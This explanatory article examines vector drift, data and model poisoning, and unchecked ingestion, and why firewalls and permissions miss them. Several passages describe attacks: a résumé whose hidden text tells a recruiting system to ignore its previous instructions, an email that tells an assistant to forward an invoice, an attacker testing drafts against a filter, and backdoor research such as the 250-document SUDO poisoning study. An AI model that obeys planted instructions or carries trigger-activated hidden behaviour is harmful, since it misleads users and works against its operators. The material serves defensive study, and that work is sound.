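# Vector drift, model poisoning and unstructured data ingestion as failures that firewall-based security does not detect

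## What firewalls inspect and how AI systems take in data

Vector drift, model poisoning and the unchecked ingestion of unstructured data are three ways in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system can fail through the data it takes in. Vector drift is a growing mismatch between the numerical representations of documents that a search system has stored and the queries, documents or software now in use. Model poisoning is deliberate tampering with a model, either through its training examples or directly in its parameters. Unchecked ingestion occurs when a system collects and uses emails, PDFs, web pages and similar material whose contents nobody has tested. None of these failures requires a break-in, because the data can arrive through connections that an organisation opened on purpose.

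Security teams built most of their defences to control traffic and access, rather than to detect failures in AI systems. Firewalls control traffic between networks. Logins, file permissions and scanners for confidential data determine which people and programs may enter a system, read from it or take data out. How well these controls protect an AI system depends on which properties of the data they examine and how the data arrives.

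### What each control examines

*Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines firewalls as devices or programs that control the flow of traffic between networks or hosts with different levels of security. Vendors have since renamed and bundled many of the features, but current products still build on the same basic types of firewall.

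Data crosses a network in packets, each with a header containing addresses and other delivery information, and a payload containing the content. The simplest firewall, the packet filter, compares headers with a list of rules. According to NIST, it checks the source and destination addresses, the protocol, the direction of travel and sometimes the port numbers, which identify a service (port 80 usually means a web server). It then passes or drops the packet without analysing the payload. NIST advises organisations to block all traffic that their policy does not expressly permit.

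A stateful firewall also tracks connections. For example, an office computer at 192.168.1.100 might open a connection from its port 1030 to port 80 of an outside server at 192.0.2.71. The firewall checks the attempt against its rules, records it in a table as "initiated", and changes the entry to "established" once the two machines have completed their opening exchange. It then lets through packets that match the entry. If an outsider forges a packet whose header marks it as part of an existing connection, the firewall finds no matching entry and blocks the packet. Because replies match an entry in the table, the firewall admits the reply to any request it allowed from inside the network, including a web page that an AI assistant requested.

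Application firewalls also examine the traffic of particular programs. According to NIST, they can detect forbidden types of email attachment, such as executable files, block the command that writes files to a file server, or flag a username 1,000 characters long. Some gateways also decrypt traffic, examine it and encrypt it again, but they let through any traffic they cannot decrypt.

A web application firewall is a specialised firewall that sits in front of an organisation's web server and inspects visitors' requests. It typically checks for signs of familiar attacks on server software, such as fragments of database commands in a form field or script code in a comment, and blocks requests that resemble these attacks. It is usually set up to protect the server from its visitors, so the outside pages that an AI system fetches do not pass through it.

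Data-loss scanners mostly check outgoing data. They examine emails, uploads and copied files for material that should not leave, such as sixteen digits that satisfy the check-digit rule for payment cards, a confidentiality label, or a passage that matches the fingerprint of a registered document. The scanner then passes the item, blocks it, encrypts it or alerts someone. Because it looks for secret content, it does not detect a false statement that contains none.

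File and database permissions do not check content. An operating system checks whether a file's access list allows a user or program to perform an operation, such as reading or writing. A database does the same for tables and sometimes for single rows, so an account may be allowed to read customer records but not add to them. Permissions do not prevent an account with write access from storing false information.

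### Three routes into an AI system

Data that an AI system takes in through training has the longest-lasting effect. A language model has a very large number of parameters, or weights, which training adjusts so that the model's output better fits the examples. Developers first pre-train a model on general text, much of it from the web, and may then fine-tune it on a smaller set for a particular task. Each example's influence is spread across the weights, so it can't be deleted like a row in a database, and correcting a bad influence usually requires more training.

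In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued guidance on this material together with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cyber-security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), the agencies distinguish three kinds of web-scale training set, which differ in who controls the content at the moment of collection:

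- Curated sets such as LAION-2B point to material that sits on other people's websites. Some of those domains expire. Anyone who buys one can replace the content behind the link, so that later downloaders receive something other than what the curator saw. The agencies call this split-view poisoning.
- Collected sets such as Wikipedia's come as periodic snapshots. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits a page shortly before a scheduled snapshot, and the snapshot preserves the edit even if volunteers reverse it soon afterwards.
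- Web-crawled sets have neither a trusted curator nor an original version against which to compare a later copy.

An organisation that never trains a model can still inherit such data by downloading a model that somebody else trained. The NSA and its partners warn that compromised material affects every model that developers later build on the original.

Data can also enter an AI system more quickly through a vector index, a store that returns the items closest in meaning to a query. Most retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) relies on such an index. RAG combines a pre-trained language model with external knowledge sources, according to *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software risks.

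The ingestion pipeline fills the index automatically. It collects documents, extracts their text and cuts it into chunks, typically of 200 to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) according to an online guide by jinnu92. An encoder converts each chunk into a list of numbers, which the pipeline stores with the original text and details such as author and date. When a user asks a question, the encoder converts it the same way, the index returns the nearest chunks, and the application gives their text to the language model along with the question. The model's weights do not change, so a new document can influence answers as soon as the pipeline has processed it, and it stops doing so once somebody removes it from the index.

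Data can also go directly into the model's working context, the text available to it while it produces a response. An inbox summariser loads emails, a support system loads customers' tickets, and a browsing agent loads web pages and PDFs. Much of this text comes from strangers, and it can influence the response without being used for training or added to an index. It normally disappears when the session ends, but some assistants save notes to a memory that later sessions load. The security vendor Invicti points out in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that malicious instructions in such a memory, or in a RAG collection, affect every later interaction that draws on that memory or collection.

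Instructions of this sort are possible because a language model receives commands and material in the same stream of text. Database programmers solved a similar problem with the parameterised query, which sends a command and a user's input separately so that the database never executes the input. Jason Soroko of the certificate company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that language models have no equivalent, and that every countermeasure therefore lowers the probability of an attack without bringing it to zero. Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker hides instructions in content that a model will process on someone else's behalf, and the model follows them. (In direct prompt injection, the user types the instructions.)

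OWASP illustrates the indirect form with a résumé. The applicant uses white text on a white background to instruct the system to ignore its previous instructions and recommend the candidate. A recruiter who opens the file sees an ordinary résumé, but the pipeline extracts the hidden text too. When the recruiter asks about the candidate's qualifications, the model retrieves the hidden instruction and follows it.

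The same web page can end up in a training crawl, a company's vector index and a browsing agent's context, and it stays in each for a different length of time.

### Why no schema check applies

Résumés, emails and web pages are unstructured data because their meaning is in free text, images or sound, with no predefined fields. Structured data has a schema, a set of rules about which fields exist and what each may contain. In a table of orders, for example, the database can reject "tomorrow" as a date and –4 as a quantity before anyone uses the record.

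A schema cannot test whether the sentence "Customers may return goods within 90 days" is true. If the actual limit is 30 days, the sentence is still grammatical and still looks like a return policy. A program can check details such as the file type, the size or the sender's address. Many business records mix structured and unstructured data. A support ticket has a number, a priority and a customer code that a schema can test, followed by a description in which the customer may write anything.

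Schema checks also miss some errors. A column that accepts whole numbers will accept 90 when the correct value is 30. But a numeric field limits the error to a wrong number, whereas a free-text field can carry a false claim, a contradiction of another document or an instruction to the model.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An encoder converts a text or image into a list of numbers called an embedding, or vector. Developers train encoders to give items with similar meanings similar embeddings, even when the items share few words. For example, a report that quarterly revenue exceeded projections should have an embedding similar to that of a report that third-quarter income beat forecasts. Embeddings commonly contain 768 or 1,536 numbers, according to jinnu92.

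A vector index needs a measure of closeness, and a common choice is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors *a* and *b* it is the dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result ranges from 1, when the vectors point in the same direction, to –1, when they point in opposite directions. It is 0 when they are at a right angle. In a two-dimensional example, suppose a customer asks about refunds and the encoder turns the query into (1, 0). The company's real refund policy has the embedding (0.8, 0.6).

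- The dot product is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8.
- The query has length 1, and the document has length √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1.
- The similarity is therefore 0.8 / (1 × 1) = 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees.

A parking notice with the embedding (0, 1) would score 0 against the same query, so the index ranks the refund policy first. Comparing a query with every one of millions of chunks takes too long for many applications, so most large indexes use approximate methods that search only the promising regions and occasionally miss a close neighbour.

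Cosine similarity ignores length, so an embedding of (8, 6) would also score 0.8. That score may be high for one encoder and ordinary for another. The ranking determines which text reaches the model. Because the score compares embeddings and does not check facts, a forged refund policy in similar wording would score about as high as the genuine one.

The coordinates also depend on the encoder. If engineers replace it, the new encoder may give the same refund policy very different coordinates. If the old and new vectors have the same number of dimensions, the system can still compute a score between a new query and an old document, but that score no longer measures similarity of meaning.

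### Accident and attack

"Vector drift" has no standard definition. The NSA guidance defines data drift, a related but different idea, and OWASP's 2025 entry on vectors and embeddings lists no form of drift among its risks. Engineers use the term, and the similar "embedding drift", for several situations:

- The encoder changes, while the index still holds embeddings from the old one.
- The documents change, while the index still holds embeddings of earlier versions.
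- The queries change, for example because customers start asking about a new product in new words.
- The statistical distribution of embeddings moves over time, whether or not search results suffer.

The last usage comes from monitoring and is broader than the others because it includes distribution shifts that harm nobody. The other three all involve a growing mismatch between the stored embeddings and the encoder, documents or queries now in use. This mismatch usually results from ordinary maintenance or the passage of time. Someone with write access to the index could also produce a similar mismatch by deliberately altering embeddings, so the mismatch alone does not establish the cause.

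Model poisoning is deliberate by definition. The term covers training-data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training examples to change what a model learns, and weight tampering, in which the attacker changes the parameters or the model file directly. Accidental errors, such as an employee mislabeling a thousand images, do not count as poisoning, even though the trained model may perform just as poorly.

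Some attackers aim to damage a model generally, while others install a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger occurs in the input. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* warns that such a model may behave normally until the trigger arrives, which makes the change hard to find by testing. OWASP also mentions model files that run harmful code as soon as someone loads them. This is conventional malware, and it can do damage even if the model's answers remain sound.

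Unchecked ingestion can let in both accidental errors and attacks. A pipeline may accidentally index last year's price list alongside this year's, or a text extractor may drop a table's column headings. In retrieval poisoning, someone deliberately adds documents to the store so that the system will retrieve them and change its answers. These documents may contain only false information, but if they contain instructions for the model, as the résumé did, the attack is also an indirect prompt injection.

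The NSA and its partners suggest, as a rule of thumb, that gradual change more likely indicates drift and abrupt, dramatic change more likely indicates an attacker. This is a reasonable first guess for a model that processes a steady stream of inputs, but it works poorly for the failures described above. Replacing an encoder can disrupt an index overnight with no attacker involved, and a successful backdoor may leave ordinary accuracy unchanged. To tell accident from attack, an investigator needs to know who changed what and when, as well as how performance changed over time.

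### How official lists classify the risks

In their guidance, the NSA and its partners sort data risks into three areas and relate them to a six-stage life cycle, from planning a system to operating it. Risks in the data supply chain involve third-party material and apply at every stage. Maliciously modified data is a risk from data collection onwards, and data drift is a risk only once a system is in use. The agencies recommend measures for each area, such as digital signatures and continuous monitoring.

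They define data drift as a change in the statistical properties of an operating AI system's inputs compared with its training data, and regard the resulting loss of accuracy as natural and expected. One of their examples is an upstream data source that switches from miles to kilometres. Another is a merger that changes which employees open which files, so that a security model mistakes normal work for a threat. Vector drift can count as data drift when users' questions change, but not when engineers replace the encoder and the questions stay the same.

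The agencies also discuss missing metadata, statistical bias and unintended duplicates under the label "maliciously modified data", although these problems typically arise without malice. OWASP's 2025 entry on vectors and embeddings similarly allows for data poisoning that occurs "unintentionally". A count of poisoning cases drawn from documents that use these categories may therefore include accidents.

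OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the risks to software built on large language models (LLMs). In the 2025 edition, the entry on data and model poisoning covers the manipulation of pre-training, fine-tuning and embedding data. The entry on vector and embedding weaknesses gives five example risks. Three mainly concern confidentiality: unauthorised access to embeddings, leaks between groups that share a database, and attempts to reconstruct the original text from its embedding. The other two are poisoned data and unwanted changes in a model's behaviour after developers add retrieval, such as a loss of empathy in its replies.

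The entries overlap. A document planted in a vector index fits both, and the résumé with hidden instructions, which OWASP places under vector weaknesses, is also a case of prompt injection.

OWASP published a new edition in August 2026. In its announcement, OWASP (2026) mentions updated rankings and expanded threat coverage but does not print the full order. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* agree on that order, and Invicti adds the changes in scope:

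| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Change in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Adds instructions hidden in images, audio or video, and instructions that persist in memory |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Includes failures of trust in downloaded artefacts |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Absorbs "fine-tuning subversion" |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Adds wrong outputs that trigger actions in other systems |
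| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | None |

The change to the poisoning entry looks modest, since the 2025 text already listed fine-tuning as a stage that attackers can target. ReversingLabs reports that the vector entry also expanded to cover terminal escape sequences and automatic link fetching. This appears to be a mistake, because Invicti places both additions under improper output handling, and the expert ReversingLabs quotes in the next sentence is also talking about output handling.

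A risk can fall in the 2026 OWASP ranking without becoming rarer, because practitioners' votes determine three-quarters of the ranking. The other quarter is based on 7,714 collected incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Invicti reports that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone, and that OWASP kept it first on the argument that heavy defensive effort holds the count down. That may well be right, but the count could also be low because prompt injection is uncommon or poorly recorded.

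Misinformation moved the other way, from near the bottom of the voters' ranking to near the top in the incident record. The security vendor Mend.io, in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, concludes that practitioners concentrate on attackers while the most expensive failures involve no attacker. The incident data supports a weaker version of this claim, because the ranking draws on how often each type of failure occurs, not on what it costs. The data is still a reason to take accidental failures seriously, though OWASP's list has no entry for vector drift.

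## Why perimeter controls do not register these failures

Perimeter and access controls can work as intended while an AI system fails, because false text, poisoned training data and mismatched embeddings usually leave the properties that these controls test unchanged. This argument is based on the design of the controls rather than on measurements, so it can show that a control cannot detect a failure, but not how often the failure happens.

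### A false PDF, a scraped page and an encoder upgrade

Suppose a supplier emails a PDF data sheet that gives a valve's maximum pressure as 16 bar, when the true limit is 10. The customer's ingestion pipeline indexes suppliers' documents for a maintenance assistant. On its way to the index, the PDF meets several controls:

- The packet filter checks the addresses and port. The company accepts email from outside, so the packets pass.
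- The stateful firewall checks that the packets belong to a connection in its table, and they do.
- The mail gateway checks the attachment's type and searches it for known malware. The company permits PDFs, and this one contains no harmful code. The gateway may also confirm that the message came from the supplier's domain.
- The data-loss scanner, if it examines incoming mail at all, searches for confidential material. A pressure limit is not confidential.
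- The database checks whether the pipeline's account may write to the index. It may, since filling the index is the pipeline's job.

A web application firewall inspects the file only if the supplier uploads it through a website. It would then search for database commands or script code and find none. Every check gives the correct result, but the assistant still gives a technician the wrong pressure limit for the valve, 16 bar. A typing error and deliberate sabotage would both pass, because no control compares the figure with the valve's actual rating.

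The cryptographic hashes, digital signatures and encryption that NSA and its partners recommend for AI data would not help much here. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file, so it would show that the PDF had stayed the same since someone computed the code. A signature would show that the supplier had approved the PDF, and encryption would protect it in transit. None of these measures checks whether the figures in the PDF are correct. The agencies acknowledge this limit when they discuss content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits. They say these records give context but cannot establish by themselves that the content is true. They also advise organisations to verify before ingestion, as far as possible, that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material. That would address the problem, but it requires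 someone or something to judge the content.

When a web page is collected for a training set, the organisation's own crawler requests it, so the firewall permits the outgoing request and admits the reply. Encryption ensures that the page arrives as the server sent it, but does not check what the publisher wrote. A gateway that decrypts the traffic can search for malicious scripts, but the poison may be ordinary prose. A blocklist helps against known dangerous sites, though an attacker who buys an expired domain may inherit its clean record. If the publisher has a web application firewall, it inspects the crawler's request, not the article sent back. The data-loss scanner finds no secrets in the request, and the crawler's account has permission to save the page.

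A hash can help in this case if somebody computes it before the attacker changes the page. If a curator recorded the hash while reviewing the page, later downloaders can detect split-view poisoning because replaced content produces a different hash, although a harmless correction does too. If the crawler computes the first hash after the attacker's edit, that hash matches the poisoned version. The damage appears only after training, perhaps months after the connection closed.

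An encoder upgrade can cause vector drift without any outsider if engineers switch to a new encoder and leave the old embeddings in the index. If the encoder runs on the company's own servers, no new traffic needs to cross the firewall. If an outside provider hosts it, requests go to the same address and port as before, with a different model name in the payload. The data-loss scanner finds the same kind of text as before the upgrade, and the engineers have permission to change the setting. A hash of the index confirms that the stored embeddings are unchanged, even though they should have been regenerated with the new encoder.

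A database can catch a mismatch between the encoders used for documents and queries if their vectors differ in length. For example, one that expects 768 numbers will reject a query of 1,536. But if both encoders produce 768 numbers, the search returns ten documents in the usual time without an error, even though their ranking is no longer meaningful.

### The confused deputy

Permissions have a further weakness, which computer scientists knew about long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy recounted a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler had permission to write files in that directory so that it could record usage statistics. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output,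 and one named the billing file in SYSX. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The customer had used the compiler's rights to do something his own rights did not allow. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler, which "serves two masters" (Tymshare and the customer), could not specify whose authority it was using for each file. Blocking the billing file's name would have left the directory's other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

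Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. A customer would have to supply a capability for the output file, and could not supply one for a billing file he had no right to use. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that capability systems differ fundamentally from conventional access control, and formally defined freedom from confused-deputy attacks.

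An outsider can trick an email assistant that reads a user's mailbox and sends messages into misusing its access. Without logging in to the mailbox, a stranger can send it an email containing an instruction to forward the latest invoice. If the model complies, the mail server receives a valid request from an authorised account. The server checks whether the account may send mail, but has no record of who prompted the message.

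Capabilities offer less protection here than they did at Tymshare, because the user may have good reason to give the assistant both access to the mailbox and permission to send messages. A language model also doesn't receive the stranger's words as a separate item, whereas the compiler did receive the customer's file name separately.

The confused deputy problem explains indirect prompt injection, but it doesn't explain every case where permissions fail to protect an AI system. For example, the valve data sheet contains no command, and an encoder upgrade involves no misuse of authority.

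### Prompt injection and SQL injection

Security specialists often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form and the database executes it. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. He worries that people who know how to fix SQL injection will expect a similar fix for language models.

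A parameterised query works because a database handles commands and data differently. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, including the developer's instructions and a stranger's email. Developers can mark the email as data, train the model to prioritise the developer's instructions, or add a detector for suspicious text. David C regards all of these as attempts to make the model separate instructions from data, which it does not inherently do. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

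Pattern matching is particularly vulnerable to rephrasing. A filter can block the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker can rephrase it endlessly. Web application firewalls also miss some rephrased attacks on databases, but a well-built website has parameterised queries as a second defence.

David C's claim covers only current models, and he recommends limits that operate outside them. He cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then not use any tool that the developers would deny the stranger. This is ordinary access control, except that permissions depend on where the text came from as well as on who is logged in. The drawback is that the assistant could not file an invoice from a stranger unless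 strangers were allowed to file invoices.

He also recommends keeping detailed logs. Attackers usually need several attempts to refine an injection, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

### Filtering when bad documents are rare

Content filters, some of which vendors sell as AI firewalls, examine the text that conventional controls ignore. However, poisoned documents may be so rare in a large collection that even an accurate filter flags mostly clean ones. Suppose that a collection of 10 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, which was enough to install a backdoor in one laboratory experiment. A filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones would flag 225 poisoned documents and about 10,000 clean ones.

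- It flags 250 × 0.9 = 225 poisoned documents.
- It also flags 9,999,750 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 clean documents.
- The share of flags that are correct is 225 / 10,225, or about 2%.

A reviewer would have to read about 45 flagged documents to find one that was poisoned. Reading all the flagged documents at two minutes each would take roughly 340 hours, and the reviewer might not recognise the poisoned ones.

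The same filter takes much less work to use if the developers drop whatever it flags. They lose one clean document in a thousand, which hardly matters in a general web crawl but matters more in a company's index, where a dropped file may be the only copy of a contract. The losses may also be concentrated in one subject. For example, a filter that searches for hidden instructions might remove the security manuals that quote them.

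Dropping the flagged documents leaves 25 poisoned ones in the collection. An attacker who needs 250 to survive can respond by sending 2,500:

| Poisoned documents sent | Caught | Clean documents flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Poisoned documents that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 225 | about 10,000 | 2% | 25 |
| 2,500 | 2,250 | about 10,000 | 18% | 250 |

The larger attack is easier to notice only if someone examines a sample of what the filter removes. The calculation also assumes that the filter keeps catching 90%. An attacker with access to the filter could test drafts against it and send only those that pass.

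### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Theorists have shown that inspecting the finished model instead of the data can also fail. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can make a tiny change to any application, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it.

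In one formal definition of a backdoor, a dishonest training algorithm returns a classifier *h* and a key *k*. A second algorithm uses *k* to turn any input *x* into a nearby input *x′* for which the classifier gives the opposite answer, *h*(*x′*) = –*h*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish *h* from an honestly trained classifier.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a company training a classifier for a bank can hide a backdoor in it that the bank cannot detect. The paper covers two levels of access. In the first, the bank can only submit inputs and observe the answers, and the company can put a backdoor in any classifier by adding a hidden check for a digital signature. Only someone with the secret key can produce an input that passes the check, so the bank will not find one by testing. Like most of cryptography,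 this proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

The stronger result applies even if the bank has the training data and every weight. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. To find the backdoor, the bank would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe to be intractable. The proofs cover two types of simple neural network with a single hidden layer. Where they apply, a scanner at the bank's network perimeter would also fail, because the model file in transit contains no more information than the bank already has.

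*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) identifies another weakness in the 2022 work. In one of its single-layer constructions, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as those found with the key. The 2026 paper also proves a stronger result for some deep networks that begin with a fixed layer of random weights. The holder of the key can change an input substantially while the output stays almost the same, and even unlimited computing power could not reliably reveal that the model had been tampered with. Developers normally train the first layer of a language model, so the theorem does not cover typical language models.

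In all these constructions, the attacker controls all or part of the training process. An outsider who can only plant documents has less power. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected in 2022 that backdoors installed by data poisoning would be detectable. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related result for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels, or desired responses, attached to poisoned examples. If a certain number of labelled examples is enough to teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the same number can train a second model to recognise it too.

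Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One trigger depended on a single secret position in a list of 16 numbers. After training on 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85–93%. When the trigger rule resembled a hard cryptographic problem, both sides stayed at about 50%, which is chance. So the defender could learn any rule that the attacker could install. But the defender started with labelled examples of the trigger, and a company that does not suspect a backdoor has none, so the result offers little help in discovering that one exists.

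A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see. Their method builds on an older technique for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds correctly on 85% of random inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* – *u*, and then add the results. All three steps succeed about 61% of the time (0.85³), so the user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. This works even if the program always fails on *x* + *y*, because the user never asks it to add *x* and *y* directly.

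The 2024 paper extends this idea to machine learning. Its proofs cover tasks in which the correct answers nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or certain other regular patterns, including shallow decision trees. The defender needs to know that the model is accurate on average, which a random sample can establish, but does not need to trust it on any particular input. The proofs do not cover open-ended text, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe them as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real systems.

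A few rounds of further training are not a reliable substitute. The 2022 paper proves that an attacker can rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same outputs but does not change under standard gradient-based training.

### What conventional controls still stop

The firewall admitted the valve data sheet and the scraped page because its rules allowed them, and it has no traffic to inspect when an encoder upgrade sends nothing across the network. Security writers often say that AI attacks "bypass" firewalls, which is misleading in these cases and obscures how much conventional controls restrict an attacker.

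Perimeter controls can prevent direct changes to a data store. If the internet cannot reach a vector index and only the pipeline's account may write to it, an outsider has to plant documents in a source that the pipeline reads. To tamper with a model's weights, an attacker needs write access to the model file or to wherever the company downloads it from. If the developer signed the original file, a signature check will expose a later substitution.

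Controls on outbound traffic can limit the damage after an attack has succeeded. If a hijacked assistant tries to send a confidential file to the attacker's server, a firewall that permits only listed destinations will block the connection. But it will not block a leak through a permitted service, as in EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Theft of a model's weights is a more conventional problem. File permissions limit who can read the weights, and an alarm on unusual outbound volume has a fair chance of detecting a transfer because the files are so large. A model with 70 billion parameters occupies 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, whereas a poisoned document may occupy a few kilobytes.

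A contributor to the trade publication Techzine overlooks most of this in calling existing security systems "woefully unprepared" for AI threats. The contributor offers no data, but is right that conventional tools do not search ordinary prose for manipulative instructions or check whether a model's answers are true. The contributor also claims that altered training data corrupts all of a model's outputs, but then notes that poisoned models often work as expected until triggered. Another example in the column, employees pasting secrets into public chatbots, is the kind of leak data-loss scanners are meant to catch, even if older ones do not cover chatbots.

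The contributor concedes that existing controls are generally very effective against traditional threats and that companies should keep them. They also help against AI attacks that need write access or an outbound connection. David C advises buyers of products meant to fill the remaining gap to beware of vendors who claim to "stop" prompt injection, and to look for those who understand how their product reduces it.

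## Experiments on poisoned training data and model weights

Training treats a poisoned example the same way as a clean one. During pre-training, a language model predicts each next token in a document. The training program calculates the loss, a measure of error equal to –log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. This step rewards accurate prediction of whatever the documents contain, including lies and nonsense.

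During training, surprising text influences a model more than predictable text does. The slope of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for the correct token is *p* – 1, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. The slope is –0.1 for a token given a probability of 0.9 and –0.999 for one given a probability of 0.001, which is about ten times as large in magnitude. This helps explain how a few strange documents can change a model already trained on billions of ordinary ones.

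### How a trigger comes to control a behaviour

A toy model with two weights shows how a backdoor forms. Suppose the model chooses between continuing a text in English and in German, and that a higher score *s* makes German more likely:

*s* = *b* + *w* × *t*

Here *t* is 1 if the trigger appears in the text and 0 otherwise, and the model learns *b* and *w* during training. Let *q* be the probability of German, 1 / (1 + e^–*s*), and let *y* be 1 if the training document continues in German and 0 if it continues in English. The slope of the loss is *q* – *y* with respect to *b* and (*q* – *y*) × *t* with respect to *w*.

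- An English document without the trigger has *t* = 0. Training lowers *b* and leaves *w* alone.
- A poisoned document has the trigger followed by German, so *t* = 1. Training raises both *b* and *w*.

After training on enough of both, *b* might be –5 and *w* might be 10. The probability of German is then 0.7% without the trigger and 99.3% with it. Extra English documents make *b* more negative, so the poison has to raise *w* a little further, but they never lower *w*. In a real network the same weights serve many purposes, so clean training can also weaken the backdoor.

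Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because, when the trigger is absent, the result depends only on *b*. A tester is also unlikely to guess the trigger, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences.

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg poisoned image classifiers by adding a small pattern to some training images and changing their labels. One classifier identified street signs normally but mistook a stop sign with a particular sticker, the trigger, for a speed-limit sign. Triggers in text can be tokens, whole sentences or a writing style, according to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026).

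### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published test of this attack in pre-training. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient amount, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

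The researchers made each poisoned document by taking up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary text, adding the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then adding 400 to 900 random tokens from a vocabulary. A model with the backdoor should write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. Anthropic says in its summary that the team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pre-training. Other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, can only be measured reliably after fine-tuning.

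The team measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means the text is about as unpredictable as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. The team had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, since the text had visibly broken down by then.

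The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents and succeeded at every size with 250. With 250 documents, Anthropic's charts show a final rise in perplexity of about 240 for the smallest model, which has 600 million parameters, and roughly 400 to 500 for the others. With 500 documents, the final rise was between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes. The team did not test any number between 100 and 250. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the backdoor began to work after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, which suggests that those sizes need fewer than 250.

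### Why a constant count matters

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, for example 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models are harder to attack because they train on more text. The poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares the two assumptions using these figures.

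| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed to reach 0.1% | Share represented by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, the largest model takes about 22 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest. If 250 documents are enough for both, the attacker's work stays the same, while the largest model's developer has about 22 times as much text to check.

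Souly and colleagues suggest that although more clean text dilutes the poison, larger models may offset this by learning from fewer examples. Dilution seems weak even when model size stays the same, since the backdoor appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents whether models were trained on half the usual amount of text, the usual amount or double.

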